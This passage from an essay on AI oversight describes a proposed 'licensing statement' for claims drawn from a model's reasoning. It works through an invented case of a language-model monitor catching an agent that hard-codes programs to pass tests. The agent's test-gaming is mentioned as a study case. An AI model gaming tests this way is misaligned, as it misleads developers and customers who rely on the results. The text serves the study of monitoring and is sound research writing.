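Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight based on a model's reasoning should attach a short licensing statement, which sets out what the evidence justifies concluding. The statement specifies the property, the evidence examined and the links between the evidence and the claim. Each link is supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if all the links it needs are supported, conditionally licensed if some are assumed and the rest are supported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

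Suppose the developer of the agent that hard-coded its prime numbers collects 200 of the agent's programs, and hidden tests show that 40 are hard-coded. A second language model, acting as monitor, flags 38 of these and 8 of the other 160. These figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Catch hard-coded programs before anyone accepts them, and record why the agent wrote them |
| Properties | Monitorability for catching them, mechanistic faithfulness for the record |
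| Scope | One version of the agent, 200 short Python functions |
| Evidence examined | The code and the raw chain of thought |
| Monitor | A named language model with fixed instructions |
| Comparison | Never raising an alert, which is right in 160 cases; the same monitor without the chain of thought |
| Link from computation to chain of thought | Assumed. Interventions on the activations could test it |
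| Link from chain of thought to code | Assumed. Editing the plan and checking whether the code changes could test it |
| Link from code and chain of thought to verdict | Supported. The monitor is right in 190 cases |
| Added value of the chain of thought | Unsupported. Without it, the monitor is also right in 190 cases |
| Licensed | Using the monitor to send programs like these to a reviewer |
| Conditionally licensed | Recording the agent's stated reason as its actual reason |
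| Not licensed | Claiming that the chain of thought makes the hard-coding easier to detect |

The statement prevents the developer from calling her agent "interpretable", and a customer with longer programs or a newer version can see from it that the test did not cover his case. Such a statement would also have shown that the monitor could have ignored the reasoning in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Their own statement for that experiment exposes this weakness.

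Li and colleagues label a link unsupported even when its test was merely inconclusive. A developer who gets an unclear result therefore loses her licence, while one who never tests the link keeps a conditional licence. Their template partly corrects this flaw by requiring a proposed test for every assumed link, so a customer can at least see which tests the developer has not run.
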